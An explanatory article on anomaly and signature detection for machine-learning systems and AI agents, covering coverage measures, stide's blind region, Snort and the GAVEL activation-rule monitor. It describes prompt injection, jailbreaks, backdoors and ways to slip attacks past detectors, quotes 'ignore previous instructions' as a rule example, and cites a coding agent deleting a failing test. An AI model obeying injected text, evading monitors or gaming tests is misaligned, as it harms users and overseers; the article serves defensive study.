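# Anomaly detection for machine-learning systems compared with classical intrusion detection: which threats each covers, and how well each catches new ones

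## What are signature-based and profile-based detection, and what is there to detect in a machine-learning system?

An intrusion detection system is software that watches events in a computer or network and raises an alarm when some of them look like a breach of security policy. Such systems use two main methods. Signature-based detection compares events with written descriptions of known attacks. Profile-based detection, more often called anomaly detection, learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Both methods began with ordinary computers and networks, and engineers now also apply them to machine-learning systems such as image classifiers, chatbots, and AI agents that act through software tools. People compare the two methods largely to see how well each catches attacks that nobody has described yet.

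*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes both methods. NIST released a revised draft for comment in 2012 but never finished it, so the 2007 text still stands. A companion bulletin, *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), notes that many incidents involve no malice, such as when a user mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong computer. This matters for AI agents, discussed later.

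### The two methods

A signature can be as simple as an e-mail with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe, which the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* gives as an example of the marks of known malware. A simple signature matcher compares the current event, such as a packet or a log entry, with each signature on its list. It misses the malware if the attacker renames the attachment freepics2.exe. It also misses an attack spread over several events that are not suspicious individually, because it keeps no record of earlier events. A signature can also be a logical rule, such as "raise an alarm if a program reads the password file and then opens an outside connection". Such a rule can cover several events, but someone still has to think of the attack and write the rule.

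Building a profile requires no knowledge of attacks. The software monitors typical activity for a training period, usually days and sometimes weeks, and records its characteristics. In Scarfone and Mell's example, web traffic averages 13% of the bandwidth at a network's edge during working hours, and the detector alerts an administrator when the share climbs well above that. A profile-based detector could catch a new kind of malware on its first day if the malware sends e-mail in bulk and opens large numbers of connections. It could also raise an alert over a large file transfer that the maintenance staff run once a month, if the training period missed it.

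Signature-based detection therefore treats everything not on its list as normal, while profile-based detection treats everything not seen in training as suspect. Signatures err mostly by missing new attacks, and profiles by raising alarms over new but harmless activity. Profiles miss attacks too. If an attacker was already active during the training period, the attack becomes part of "normal". A profile also cannot flag an attack that matches ordinary activity in every quantity it records.

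Scarfone and Mell also describe stateful protocol analysis, in which a vendor writes down how a protocol such as file transfer should work and the detector flags departures, for example a command sent before login that should only come after it. This method fits neither definition neatly, because it uses a description of proper behaviour, as profile-based detection does, but a person writes that description.

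The idea of a profile goes back to the 1980s. Liu, Tayeen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*, trace intrusion detection to James Anderson and credit Dorothy Denning with one of the earliest functional models. Denning's 1987 paper, *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, starts from the hypothesis that someone who exploits a system's weaknesses will use the system abnormally. The detector keeps profiles of how users and programs normally behave, compares each new audit record (a log entry of who did what) with the matching profile, updates the profile and reports anomalies. This method doesn't depend on a particular machine, vulnerability or kind of attack, so it might work on attacks nobody has seen. A profile can be as simple as the mean and standard deviation of a quantity such as the number of files a user opens in an hour, with an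 alarm whenever a new value lies more than d standard deviations from the mean. As long as normal behaviour stays the same, Chebyshev's inequality caps the share of normal values that raise an alarm at 1/d², or 6.25% for d = 4, whatever their distribution. It doesn't limit how many attacks will stay within four standard deviations.

### Detection applied to a machine-learning system

Machine learning can be used in the detector, as when a neural network inspects packets on an office network, or it can be part of the system being monitored. Liu and colleagues survey the first use, in which models learn from past traffic to identify attacks on a network. When the monitored system uses machine learning, the detector may contain none. It could be a hand-written rule that raises an alarm when an AI agent e-mails a password.

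There is some overlap, because an intrusion detector built with machine learning can itself be attacked. Liu and colleagues describe how an attacker can alter malicious traffic slightly until the model classifies it as harmless, or tamper with the model's training data. Network intrusion detectors also have a much longer record, so much of the evidence on how the two methods behave comes from them. It is less clear how far that evidence applies to machine-learning systems, since normal office traffic has little in common with the normal behaviour of a language model.

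An operator can monitor a machine-learning system's inputs, activations, outputs and tool calls. Inputs are the images, prompts and documents that go in. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Outputs are the labels or text that come out. Tool calls exist only in agents, which combine a generative model with software that lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line. The recorded sequence of an agent's calls is called a trace, as is a log of an ordinary program's system calls.

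What an operator can see depends on access. A company that rents a model over the internet usually sees its inputs and outputs but not its activations. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector for agents, assumes even less access. Because prompts and internal reasoning are often confidential, it uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which an operator can collect at the gateway between the agent and its tools. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) contrasts this kind of monitoring with MindGuard, a detector that reads a model's attention weights (internal numbers that set how strongly each piece of text influences the processing of the others). MindGuard works only where the operator has access to the model's internals.

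As for what there is to detect, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, catalogue attacks on machine-learning systems for NIST. Four of them matter most here, along with a fifth threat that needs no attacker:

- Adversarial inputs: an attacker alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misreads it. Black and white stickers on a road sign have fooled a sign classifier.
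- Backdoors: an attacker plants a pattern during training, and the finished model misbehaves when the pattern appears. A face-recognition system might admit anyone who wears a certain badge.
- Jailbreaks: a user phrases a request so that it slips past the model's safeguards. Chatbots that refused a forbidden word have accepted the same word drawn in ASCII art, a picture made of typed characters.
- Prompt injection: a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read. An e-mail can instruct an e-mail assistant to forward its owner's messages to the attacker. (Vassilev and colleagues call this the indirect form, and count jailbreaks among the direct ones.)
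- An agent's own misbehaviour: the model pursues something other than what its operator wanted. A coding agent, told to make a failing test pass, deletes the test.

That last threat falls outside the catalogue because Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out failures that arise without an adversary. A detector could therefore catch everything on their list without ever being tested on an agent that went wrong by itself. NIST has since widened its view, and its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asks about hostile data and planted backdoors, but also about uncompromised models that exploit loopholes in their instructions or pursue misaligned objectives. The mistyped address from 2007 also involved no attacker, but a person made that mistake.

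Some threats can be detected only in certain parts of a system. Monitoring tool calls cannot reveal a doctored road sign, because a sign classifier makes none. Monitoring behaviour cannot reveal a dormant backdoor, because it has no effect until it is triggered. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that even after the trigger fires, behavioural monitoring cannot tell the planted response from intended behaviour without knowing the trigger. This is right when the planted response looks like ordinary work, but it seems too strong as a general claim. If the response is an upload to an address the agent has never contacted, a profile of the agent's tool calls could flag it even if the trigger is unknown.

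Adversarial inputs are similarly difficult to detect. They may come from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, in which case a profile of inputs cannot distinguish them. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a proof by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as building a classifier that resists them, which has proved difficult.

### Three grades of novelty

A threat is novel to a detector if it was absent from everything used to build that detector, so the same jailbreak can be old to one filter and new to another. Novelty also comes in degrees, and a claim that a method "catches unknown attacks" means little unless we know how novel those attacks are.

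The least novel case is a variant of a known attack, such as the renamed freepics2.exe, or the forbidden word in ASCII art when a filter's builders had only seen it typed. A new type of attack works by a different route. If the builders collected only jailbreaks typed by users, the first instruction hidden in a web page is a new type, even if its wording is familiar. The most novel case is behaviour that nobody had thought to list, such as an agent finding its own unexpected way to satisfy the letter of its instructions. There may be no attack to describe even afterwards, only a trace that somebody recognises as wrong.

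The grades also differ in how well researchers can test for them. Researchers can simulate variants and new types by building the detector without some known attacks and then testing it on them. Unlisted behaviour is hard to test this way, because a behaviour has to be on somebody's list before it can go into a test. Vassilev and colleagues hold that a defence's value depends on how well it works against unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, and observe that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries a kind of attack the designers had not considered.

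### Trained attack classifiers

Some methods called anomaly detection don't use a profile. *Intrusion Detection*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, lists support vector machines, random forests and deep neural networks under anomaly-based detection and describes them as working on labelled traffic. If the labels mark which traffic was an attack, these are trained attack classifiers. To build one, a developer collects examples of attacks and harmless activity, labels each one, and fits a model that separates the two groups. The result differs from a signature because nobody writes a description of any attack, and from a profile because the training data includes attacks.

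The difference matters most for unfamiliar events. A profile estimates how probable an event is under normal activity, p(event | normal), and raises an alarm when that probability is low. A classifier estimates p(attack | event), which depends on the ratio of p(event | attack) to p(event | normal). For an event unlike any normal or attack example in the training data, both of those probabilities are close to zero, and the data don't determine their ratio. The classifier's answer then depends on how the model happens to extrapolate. So, unlike signatures and profiles, a classifier has no fixed default for such events.

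Other designs fall between the two methods. In *Micro-Signatures*, Harang and Mell built a detector from n-grams (short runs of consecutive bytes) taken from malicious content and from the signatures of Snort, a widely used network detector. They considered it neither signature-based nor anomaly-based, though close to both. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* describes a detector for silent failures in AI agents. It feeds 16 features of a trace to XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and reaches detection of up to 98%. Because it learned from labelled examples, that figure doesn't show how well it would detect failures unlike those in its training set.

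### Four measures

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 events, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless events | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Many papers call it recall or the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 90 out of 189, or about 48%. It drops as attacks become rarer.

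Most profiles and classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. According to Scarfone and Mell, many organisations accept that trade-off, even though it takes more of their analysts' time.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless event, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless events score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that produce too many false alarms to be usable, so a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. A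 plain signature either matches or does not, so it has no score to rank, and a fair comparison with a profile requires fixing the profile's threshold first.

The detection rate, precision and AUROC all depend on which attacks are in the test set. The 90% in the table is the detection rate for those 100 attacks. If all of them were variants of attacks the builders already had, the 90% is not an estimate of the detection rate for new types of attack.

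## What does it mean to say that a detector covers a threat?

A detector covers the attacks that it can detect under ideal conditions, according to *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a report for NIST by Mell, Hu and colleagues (2003). They treat the detection rate as a separate measurement, taken in a particular environment over a particular period. A detector that covers an attack can still miss it when traffic is heavy or the attack is disguised.

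### Counting attacks

According to Mell and colleagues, a tester can measure the coverage of a signature-based detector by counting its signatures and matching each one to a standard attack name. An anomaly detector's profile has no such entries, so the tester has to work out which known attacks it could detect. They estimate that preparing a single attack for a test takes about a person-week, so a list of 58 attacks would take one person more than a year.

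Counting a detector's signatures takes less work than running attacks against it, but it overstates the detector's coverage. A signature that matches the filename freepics.exe counts as coverage of that malware even though renaming the file defeats it. Running the attacks avoids this problem. *Evaluating Computer Intrusion Detection Systems* (Milenkoski, Vieira and colleagues, 2015) describes how evaluators measure coverage with workloads that contain only attacks. A detector that raised an alarm on every event would score 100% on such a workload, so a coverage figure means little without a false-positive rate measured at the same settings.

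The figure also depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a list contains a backdoor with one trigger and a jailbreak with nine wordings, and a detector catches the backdoor and one of the wordings. The detector covers two attacks out of two if catching any version is enough, but two out of ten if each version is a separate entry. Mell and colleagues found researchers counting in both ways, which made their results hard to compare. CVE, a standard list of software vulnerabilities, helped only partly, because an attacker can often exploit one vulnerability in several ways.

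This problem persists. MITRE's *Summiting the Pyramid 2026* (2026) starts from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques. A security team can tag each detection rule with the technique it addresses, but the tag shows only that some rule exists. MITRE instead breaks each technique down into the ways an attacker can perform it and checks coverage against those. It also rates how easily an attacker could change the signal a rule depends on. A file name, for example, is trivial to change.

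The share of attacks a detector covers gives every attack the same weight, but operators care about different attacks, so the same detector can be much more useful to one operator than to another. Mell and colleagues note that an online shop may have no interest in detecting scans of its network, whereas a military site may want every scan reported because it could precede a worse attack. A site that has patched a vulnerability may not care about attacks that exploit it.

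A detector can cover every attack on a list and still detect nothing new. Mell and colleagues list the ability to detect never-before-seen attacks as a separate measurement. They thought it generally not worth taking for the commercial products of their day because, with a few exceptions, those products relied on signatures that could detect only earlier attacks. Milenkoski and colleagues describe profile-based detectors as able to detect both known attacks and attacks on undisclosed vulnerabilities, but these detectors catch only some of the latter, depending on what happens between the attack and the alarm.

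### From an attack to an alarm

Take the AI agent that obeys a hidden instruction to forward its owner's e-mail to an attacker. A profile-based detector will raise an alarm over this only if four conditions hold:

1. The attack leaves a mark in the data that the detector monitors. If the detector monitors only the agent's written replies to its owner, the forwarding may leave no mark there.
2. The mark is abnormal. If the data contain the names of the agent's tool calls but not the recipients, and the agent forwards mail every day, one more "forward" is perfectly normal.
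3. The detector responds to that kind of abnormality. The data may include a recipient that the agent has never written to, but a profile of the order of tool calls takes no account of recipients.
4. The response is strong enough to pass the alarm threshold.

For a signature-based detector, the mark does not have to be abnormal, but it has to match a signature.

Lowering the threshold helps only when the detector has responded too weakly. If its response to the attack is zero, the same as for ordinary events, any threshold low enough to catch the attack also raises an alarm over everything else. If the attack leaves no mark in the current data, an operator can add another data source. If the mark looks normal, the operator can record more detail, in this case the recipients. If the data contain an abnormality but the detector does not respond to it, the detector needs a different design,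 or at least a different setting and a new profile.

This suggests grouping attacks by the traces they leave. Killourhy, Maxion and Tan (2004), in *A defense-centric taxonomy based on attack manifestations*, classified 25 attacks by the anomalies they produced in monitored data. Compared with a well-known classification based on the attacker's goal, such as gaining administrator privileges, theirs better predicted which attacks a detector would catch. Most lists of threats to machine-learning systems also group attacks by the attacker's aim or route. Two prompt injections can leave very different traces, so detecting one is weak evidence that a detector covers prompt injection as a whole.

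Some researchers instead use "coverage" to mean the share of normal data that a profile describes. Tandon and Chan (2010), in *Increasing Coverage to Improve Detection of Network and Host Anomalies*, studied LERAD, a program that learns rules about normal traffic, such as which ports a given address connects to. In one of their examples, three records with four attributes each contain 12 values, and the rules describe eight of them, so coverage is 0.67. This is not the share of attacks that the rules would catch. None of the rules describes the source address, so an unusual source address would not break any of them. The original LERAD deleted every rule that caused a false alarm on a second set of normal data. Tandon and Chan tried keeping such rules with less weight, or replacing them with others that described the same values. By describing more of the normal data, these changes improved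 detection accuracy by 21% to 29% at false-alarm rates below 1%.

### The case of stide

Researchers have worked out the blind region of one profile-based detector, stide (sequence time-delay embedding), in unusual detail. Stephanie Forrest's group at the University of New Mexico developed it in the 1990s. Stide monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file. During training, it slides a window of fixed length along a trace of normal calls, one call at a time, and stores every sequence that appears in the window. It then does the same with new traces and records a mismatch whenever a sequence is not in the store. Stide ignores frequency, so it treats a sequence that occurred once in training as no less normal than one that occurred a million times.

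*Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* (Li and Das, 2004) gives a small example with two system calls, a and b. The training trace is aba, and an attack produces ababa. With a window of two, the attack contains only the sequences ab and ba, which both occur in training. With a window of three, it contains aba and bab, and bab is a minimal foreign sequence, meaning that it never occurs in the training data although every shorter sequence inside it does. Stide therefore detects this attack only if its window is at least three calls long.

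Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, tested this relationship systematically with artificial data. They generated a training stream of a million symbols from an alphabet of eight. About 98% of it repeated the cycle 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, and the rest supplied rare sequences, each making up at most 0.5% of the stream. The test data repeated the same cycle, interrupted only by one minimal foreign sequence built from rare pieces. They chose each insertion so that a window straddling its edge would contain only sequences from the training data. Otherwise stide might have responded to the join instead of the anomaly.

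The anomalies were 2 to 9 symbols long and the windows 2 to 15, giving 112 combinations. Tan and Maxion also ran a Markov detector, which estimates how probable each symbol is given the symbols just before it. They counted a detection only if the detector gave its strongest possible response while its window overlapped the anomaly, and called a detector blind if its response was zero throughout.

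| Length of anomaly | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window lengths at which stide detects it (of 14) | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 84 |
| Window lengths at which the Markov detector detects it (of 14) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 112 |

Stide detected an anomaly exactly when its window was at least as long as the anomaly, which was the case in 84 of the 112 combinations of window and anomaly length (75%). The Markov detector was not blind in any of the 112. An anomaly made of rare pieces contains improbable steps, and the Markov detector can respond to those even when its window is shorter than the anomaly.

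The test favoured the Markov detector in two ways. With a short window, the detector would have had much less to respond to if the anomalies had consisted of common pieces. The background also contained no rare but harmless sequences, so the test could not measure how many false alarms the detector's sensitivity to rare sequences would cause on a real computer.

Operators usually smooth stide's output by counting the mismatches in, say, the last 20 windows and raising an alarm when the count is high enough. In stide's blind region there are no mismatches to count, so changing the threshold or the number of windows makes no difference. Lengthening each window would help, but it would require rebuilding stide's store from the training data.

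### Why six?

The title of Tan and Maxion's paper refers to an unexplained result. In 1998, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji found that they needed a window of at least six calls to detect anomalies in all of their attack traces. Another group, using different data, found that two was enough. Lee and Xiang had suggested an explanation based on conditional entropy, which measures how hard the next call is to predict from the preceding ones. In the New Mexico data, this entropy dropped to very small values at a length of about six or seven.

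Tan and Maxion found two problems with this explanation. Conditional entropy dropped similarly at a length of six in a stream of 100,000 completely random symbols, so the drop gave no information about normal behaviour. They also ran stide on 11 streams that ranged from very regular to random, each containing one symbol that was absent from the training data. Stide detected that symbol every time without a false alarm, so irregularity alone made no difference.

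A window of six looked special because of a single trace. Tan and Maxion listed the minimal foreign sequences in 11 traces of attacks on sendmail, a mail program. In ten of the traces, the shortest one was two calls long, so a window of two would have been enough. The remaining trace, from an attack called decode, contained just one minimal foreign sequence, which was six calls long (fork, connect, close, close, connect, open) and could not fit in a shorter window.

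These traces also show that the share of the map a detector covers can differ from the share of attacks it detects. With a window of two, stide covers only one of the eight anomaly lengths on the map, yet it detects ten of the 11 attack traces, because nearly all of them contain very short anomalies. The 75% also depends partly on the largest window tested. If Tan and Maxion had tested windows only up to nine, the same detector would have covered 36 of 64 combinations, or 56%, and with windows up to 30 it would have covered 88%.

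Even the number of attacks covered is open to argument here. The researchers at New Mexico had recorded a second run of decode, whose shortest minimal foreign sequence was two calls long. With a window of two, stide therefore detects this second run but misses the first. Whether it covers decode depends on whether the tester counts the two runs as one attack or as two.

An attacker can also deliberately move an attack into the blind region. Tan and Maxion's preliminary results suggested that someone who knew stide's store and window length could rewrite an attack so that its only anomalies were longer than the window. Li and Das think this would often be difficult, because most attacks leave many separate anomalies and the attacker would have to hide all of them. They counted 68 minimal foreign sequences in an attack on the screen-locking program xlock. That count supports their argument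 for xlock, but the awkward run of decode left only one such sequence.

It is also unclear what stide detected in that run. Tan and Maxion knew of no analysis showing that the attacks had caused the foreign sequences, and warned that the six calls might be normal behaviour missing from the training data. If so, the "detection" was a false alarm that happened to occur during an attack. Li and Das later listed the same six calls in the other run of decode, which makes a one-off accident less likely but doesn't show what caused them.

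### When the training data are incomplete

Tan and Maxion held that a window longer than necessary would take more computing time but not reduce accuracy. Li and Das showed that this is true only if the training data contain all of the program's normal behaviour. Otherwise, a longer window is more likely to contain a harmless sequence that stide has not stored.

The window therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Let m be the length of the shortest minimal foreign sequence in an attack, and h the length of the shortest one in new but harmless activity. Stide detects the attack if its window w is at least m, and raises no false alarms if w is at most h − 1. To do both, it needs

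m ≤ w ≤ h − 1.

Sometimes no window satisfies this. Take the training trace aba and the attack ababa again, so that m = 3, and suppose the program later produces the harmless trace baba. That trace also contains bab, so h = 3. A window of two misses the attack, and a window of three raises an alarm over both traces. More training data can increase h, but it can also increase m. If stide also trains on baba, it stops raising alarms over that trace, but bab is then in its store. The shortest foreign sequence in the attack becomes abab, so stide needs a window of four to detect the attack.

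The amount of training data stide needs varies widely between programs. Li and Das trained it on one stretch of each program's record of normal behaviour and tested it on the rest, looking for the shortest stretch that led to no false alarms with a window of six. For sendmail, in data from the security organisation CERT, 15% of the record was enough. It took 78% for the printing program lpr, 92% for the name server named, and 99% for xlock. New normal sequences were therefore still appearing almost to the end of xlock's record, and there is no reason to think they stopped there. Li and Das concluded that stide suits programs with simple functions but not internet traffic, which keeps changing. The same difficulty arises when an AI agent begins to use a tool that was absent from the training traces.

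### Combining detectors

If an operator runs two detectors and responds to an alarm from either, the pair misses only the events that both detectors miss. In *Anomaly detection in embedded systems*, Maxion and Tan (2002) propose choosing combinations on this basis, once testers have mapped where each detector works. The mapping is necessary because, as they also show, two detectors designed for the same phenomenon can perform differently even on an unquestionably anomalous event.

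Adding a detector increases coverage only if it responds to something that all the existing ones miss. On the map above, adding the Markov detector to stide removes all 28 blind combinations, but adding stide to the Markov detector gains nothing. Adding stide with a window of four to stide with a window of six also gains nothing, because any anomaly that fits into four calls fits into six. Tan and Maxion (2005), in *The Effects of Algorithmic Diversity on Anomaly Detector Performance*, observed that people commonly assumed diverse detectors would cover different anomalies, but that no one had yet measured the effect.

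In *Constructing Multi-Layered Boundary to Defend Against Intrusive Anomalies* (2005), Zhang and Shen combined four detectors on a computer running the Solaris operating system and tested them on 13 attacks. Eight were buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved memory for, and five were denial-of-service attacks, which use up a resource such as disk space.

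| Detector | Data monitored | Buffer overflows detected (of 8) | Denial-of-service attacks detected (of 5) | Total (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cross entropy | Commands typed by users | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Markov chain | Audit events | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Stide | Order of system calls | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Nearest neighbour | Frequency of system calls | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Combination | All of these | 8 | 5 | 13 |

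The combination detected every attack, but that was only one more than stide detected alone. The gain may not come entirely from combining the detectors, because Zhang and Shen used different thresholds for the combination than for the individual detectors. Three detectors could each detect all the buffer overflows, so two of the three were redundant for those attacks.

The detector that monitored typed commands never responded to the attacks, because Zhang and Shen had inserted them without any corresponding commands. Neither a different threshold nor a better algorithm would have helped with the same data. Zhang and Shen also simulated a different threat, an intruder at the keyboard, by inserting 28 blocks of another user's commands. The command detector caught 20 of them by itself, and the combination of detectors caught 23. Whether a detector is redundant therefore depends on the list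 of threats as much as on the other detectors.

### Threats that are on no list

Coverage is the share of a list of threats that a detector catches. Nobody has a list of unknown threats, so coverage of them can't be measured directly. If a vendor claims to detect 80% of unknown attacks, the percentage must refer to some set of attacks that the vendor knows about. Researchers use three kinds of test as substitutes for direct measurement.

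One way to test whether a detector catches new attacks is to hold out a type of attack when building the detector and then test the detector on it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory did this in 1999 with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. According to Mell and colleagues, the evaluation was designed mainly to find out whether detectors could catch new attacks without training on them. It tested more than 18 research systems on more than 200 instances of 58 types of attack, against a background of simulated traffic like that of an air force base. New attacks proved difficult to detect because signatures did not generalise to them and because the detectors did not analyse network protocols or computers' audit logs thoroughly enough to extract the evidence.

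A hold-out test may still measure only how well a detector handles variants of attacks it was trained on. For example, the builder of a prompt classifier might remove one jailbreak from the training data but leave 40 similar ones in.

A profile's training data should contain no attacks, but knowledge of the attacks can still influence the detector's design. Researchers arrived at stide's window of six by trying different lengths on the attack traces, so its success on decode with that window is no evidence that it would have caught decode as a new attack. Tan and Maxion note that normal data alone may not be enough to determine the best window.

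A stricter test is to stop changing the detector on a set date and try it on attacks that appeared afterwards, so that nobody can have adjusted it to suit them, even by accident. If the detector contains a language model, the date has to be later than the newest text in that model's training data, because otherwise the training data may already describe the attacks. Many of the later attacks will be variants of old ones, so the tester still has to sort them by how new they are. Normal behaviour will have changed too, so the tester also has to measure the false-positive rate again on harmless events from after the date.

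Evaluators can also test a detector on data from a new source, such as another organisation's network. This guards against a problem that Mell and colleagues describe, in which a detector learns the peculiarities of a test instead of how to recognise attacks. If all the attacks in a dataset come from one user account or network address, a detector can score very well by responding to it. The clue may be much less obvious, such as the attacker's typing speed or the length of a connection. A new source is unlikely to have the same peculiarities, so a detector that relied on them will do worse there.

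When a detector is tested at a new site, almost everything there may depart from the profile of normal activity it learned at the old one, so it could flag every attack simply because it flags everything. A fair test therefore needs either a new profile built from the new site's normal activity or a count of the false alarms that the old profile causes there.

All three tests use attacks that somebody eventually noticed. A map of anomalies like the one for stide avoids this limitation because it requires no list of attacks. It shows that stide with a window of six will miss any attack, however new, whose shortest foreign sequence is seven calls long, but it cannot show how many future attacks will be of that kind.

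## How far do signatures, rules and trained attack classifiers reach beyond known attacks?

A signature describes a known attack, but it can also match attacks developed later if it describes the weakness being exploited or a technique that many attacks share. A signature that matches only one file name or one string of bytes catches nothing new.

### A rule aimed at a weakness

Suppose a file-transfer server sets aside 100 bytes of memory for a user name but never checks how long the name is. An attacker can send a longer one, so that the extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory and make the server run the attacker's code. A rule for the network detector Snort could look like this:

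```
alert tcp any any -> any 21 (msg:"FTP user name too long";
  content:"USER "; isdataat:100,relative;
  content:!"|0A|"; within:100; sid:1000001;)
```

The part before the bracket selects connections from anywhere to port 21, which file-transfer servers use. In that traffic, Snort looks for the command USER followed by at least 100 bytes of data, with no line break (0A in hexadecimal) in the first 100. A line break would end the name, so without one the name is too long, and Snort raises an alarm with the message in the first line. The last item is the rule's serial number.

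The rule still matches if an attacker rewrites the attack code, because every attack on this weakness needs a name that doesn't fit. A signature that looks for bytes in the original code would stop working. The rule would also match an attack on another company's server with the same flaw, even if nobody had discovered the flaw there yet.

Rules about techniques can reach further. The rule from the first section raises an alarm when a program reads the password file and then opens an outside connection, regardless of how the attacker got in. It also raises a false alarm when a backup program copies the password file to a remote server every night.

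Rules for AI agents can also target either an attack's wording or the action it causes. A rule that looks for "ignore previous instructions" in web pages catches one wording of a prompt injection. A rule that raises an alarm whenever an agent sends mail to an address it first saw on a web page catches injections in any wording or language, as long as the attacker wants mail sent to such an address. It misses injections that only change the agent's answer, and it raises a false alarm when a user asks the agent to email a restaurant at the address on its website.

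### Snort against attacks newer than its rules

In *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks* (2014), Hannes Holm measured how often old rules catch new attacks. He tested Snort with an old official rule set on 356 severe attacks. The rule set predated 183 of them and could in theory have covered the other 173. Snort detected 17% of the new attacks on average, and 54% of the older ones.

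So signatures do catch some new attacks, but how many depends on which detections one counts. Holm also examined how Snort had detected the new attacks, how prone the matching rules were to false alarms, and how easily an attacker could evade them. Accounting for these factors lowered the figure to a conservative 8.2%, or about 15 of the 183, which means that roughly half of the detections came from rules an operator could not safely rely on.

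Snort detected only 54% of the attacks that were old enough for its rules to cover. Holm separated old attacks from new ones by date, so some of the new ones may be close variants of old ones. With a different mix of variants and new types, the 17% detection rate for new attacks could have been much higher or lower.

### GAVEL: rules about a model's activations

Rigid protocols help network rules, since a file-transfer client has to send USER before a name. But a user can ask a chatbot for a phishing message in many different ways, so *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) applies its rules to the model's activations instead of its text. Its rules are modeled on the rule sets that users of Snort and similar tools share.

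The rules refer to 23 "cognitive elements", which are basic activities or topics such as making a threat, telling the user to click on something, or discussing taxes. The researchers had GPT-4.1 generate short example texts for each element. They then gave each text to the monitored model with an instruction such as "Think about making threats while revising the following", and recorded the model's activations as it wrote. They trained a small neural network on these recordings, using 300 samples per element. The network estimates the probability that each element is present for each token (a word or piece of a word) the monitored model produces.

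GAVEL keeps a list of the elements that have appeared so far, usually over the whole conversation, and checks the list against rules built from AND, OR and NOT. The phishing rule is:

create content AND (tell the user to click OR tell the user to provide something OR personal information)

The rule raises an alarm when someone asks for a text message telling bank customers to follow a link and confirm their card number, because the model is creating content and telling a reader to click. A question about what phishing is shouldn't raise one. The answer may mention links, but it doesn't tell anyone to click, and a short explanation shouldn't count as created content, which the researchers define as structured text such as posts and reports.

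However, the rule doesn't test for deception, so a shop's newsletter that invites customers to click for a discount also meets both conditions. The rule for election propaganda is even broader. It requires only created content and electoral politics, so an ordinary news article about an election also matches it.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, with 100 misuse conversations of each kind and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. With the language model Mistral-7B, it detected 95% of the phishing conversations, with a false-positive rate that rounds to zero and an AUROC of 0.99. The main results for the other eight kinds are similar, with false-positive rates of at most 2%. In a separate comparison in the same paper, made to choose which activations to use, GAVEL detected 95.5% of misuse on average but flagged 14% of the harmless conversations related to e-commerce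 scams and 9% of those related to racism. Both rates are zero in the main results.

GAVEL's false-positive rate on ordinary conversations was 0.8% for the DialogueSum collection and 8.8% for UltraChat. Rules as broad as the one for phishing may cause some of the UltraChat false positives, because people often ask chatbots to write things.

The researchers also trained a classifier directly on activations from examples of the nine kinds of misuse. For phishing, it flagged 35% of the related harmless conversations, which GAVEL did not flag. This may be because phishing examples share many features with any conversation about banks, passwords or suspicious e-mails, and the labels didn't indicate which of these features mattered, whereas a person writing a rule specifies them explicitly.

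GAVEL performed well on variants. All the element examples were in English, yet it detected 95% of the phishing conversations in Spanish and 86% in Mandarin. When the researchers diluted misuse with harmless chatter, GAVEL's detection rate stayed above 85% for every kind of misuse, while GPT-4, reading the text with instructions on what to look for, detected only 12% of the conversations that fed a user's delusions. GAVEL has not been tested against an attacker who tries to get harmful output without activating the elements.

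None of this tests GAVEL on a new type of misuse, because the researchers wrote a rule for each of the nine types. They also set the thresholds using examples of each type that were kept out of the test. An operator facing a new type would have no such examples.

### When a new rule is enough

Rozenfeld and colleagues say that operators can change GAVEL's safeguards without retraining the monitored model or the detector. This holds as long as the elements a rule needs already exist. For example, an operator can combine the existing elements "masquerade as human" and "payment tools" to catch a chatbot that poses as a human and asks for gift cards. The 23 elements form 253 pairs, so many new rules are possible.

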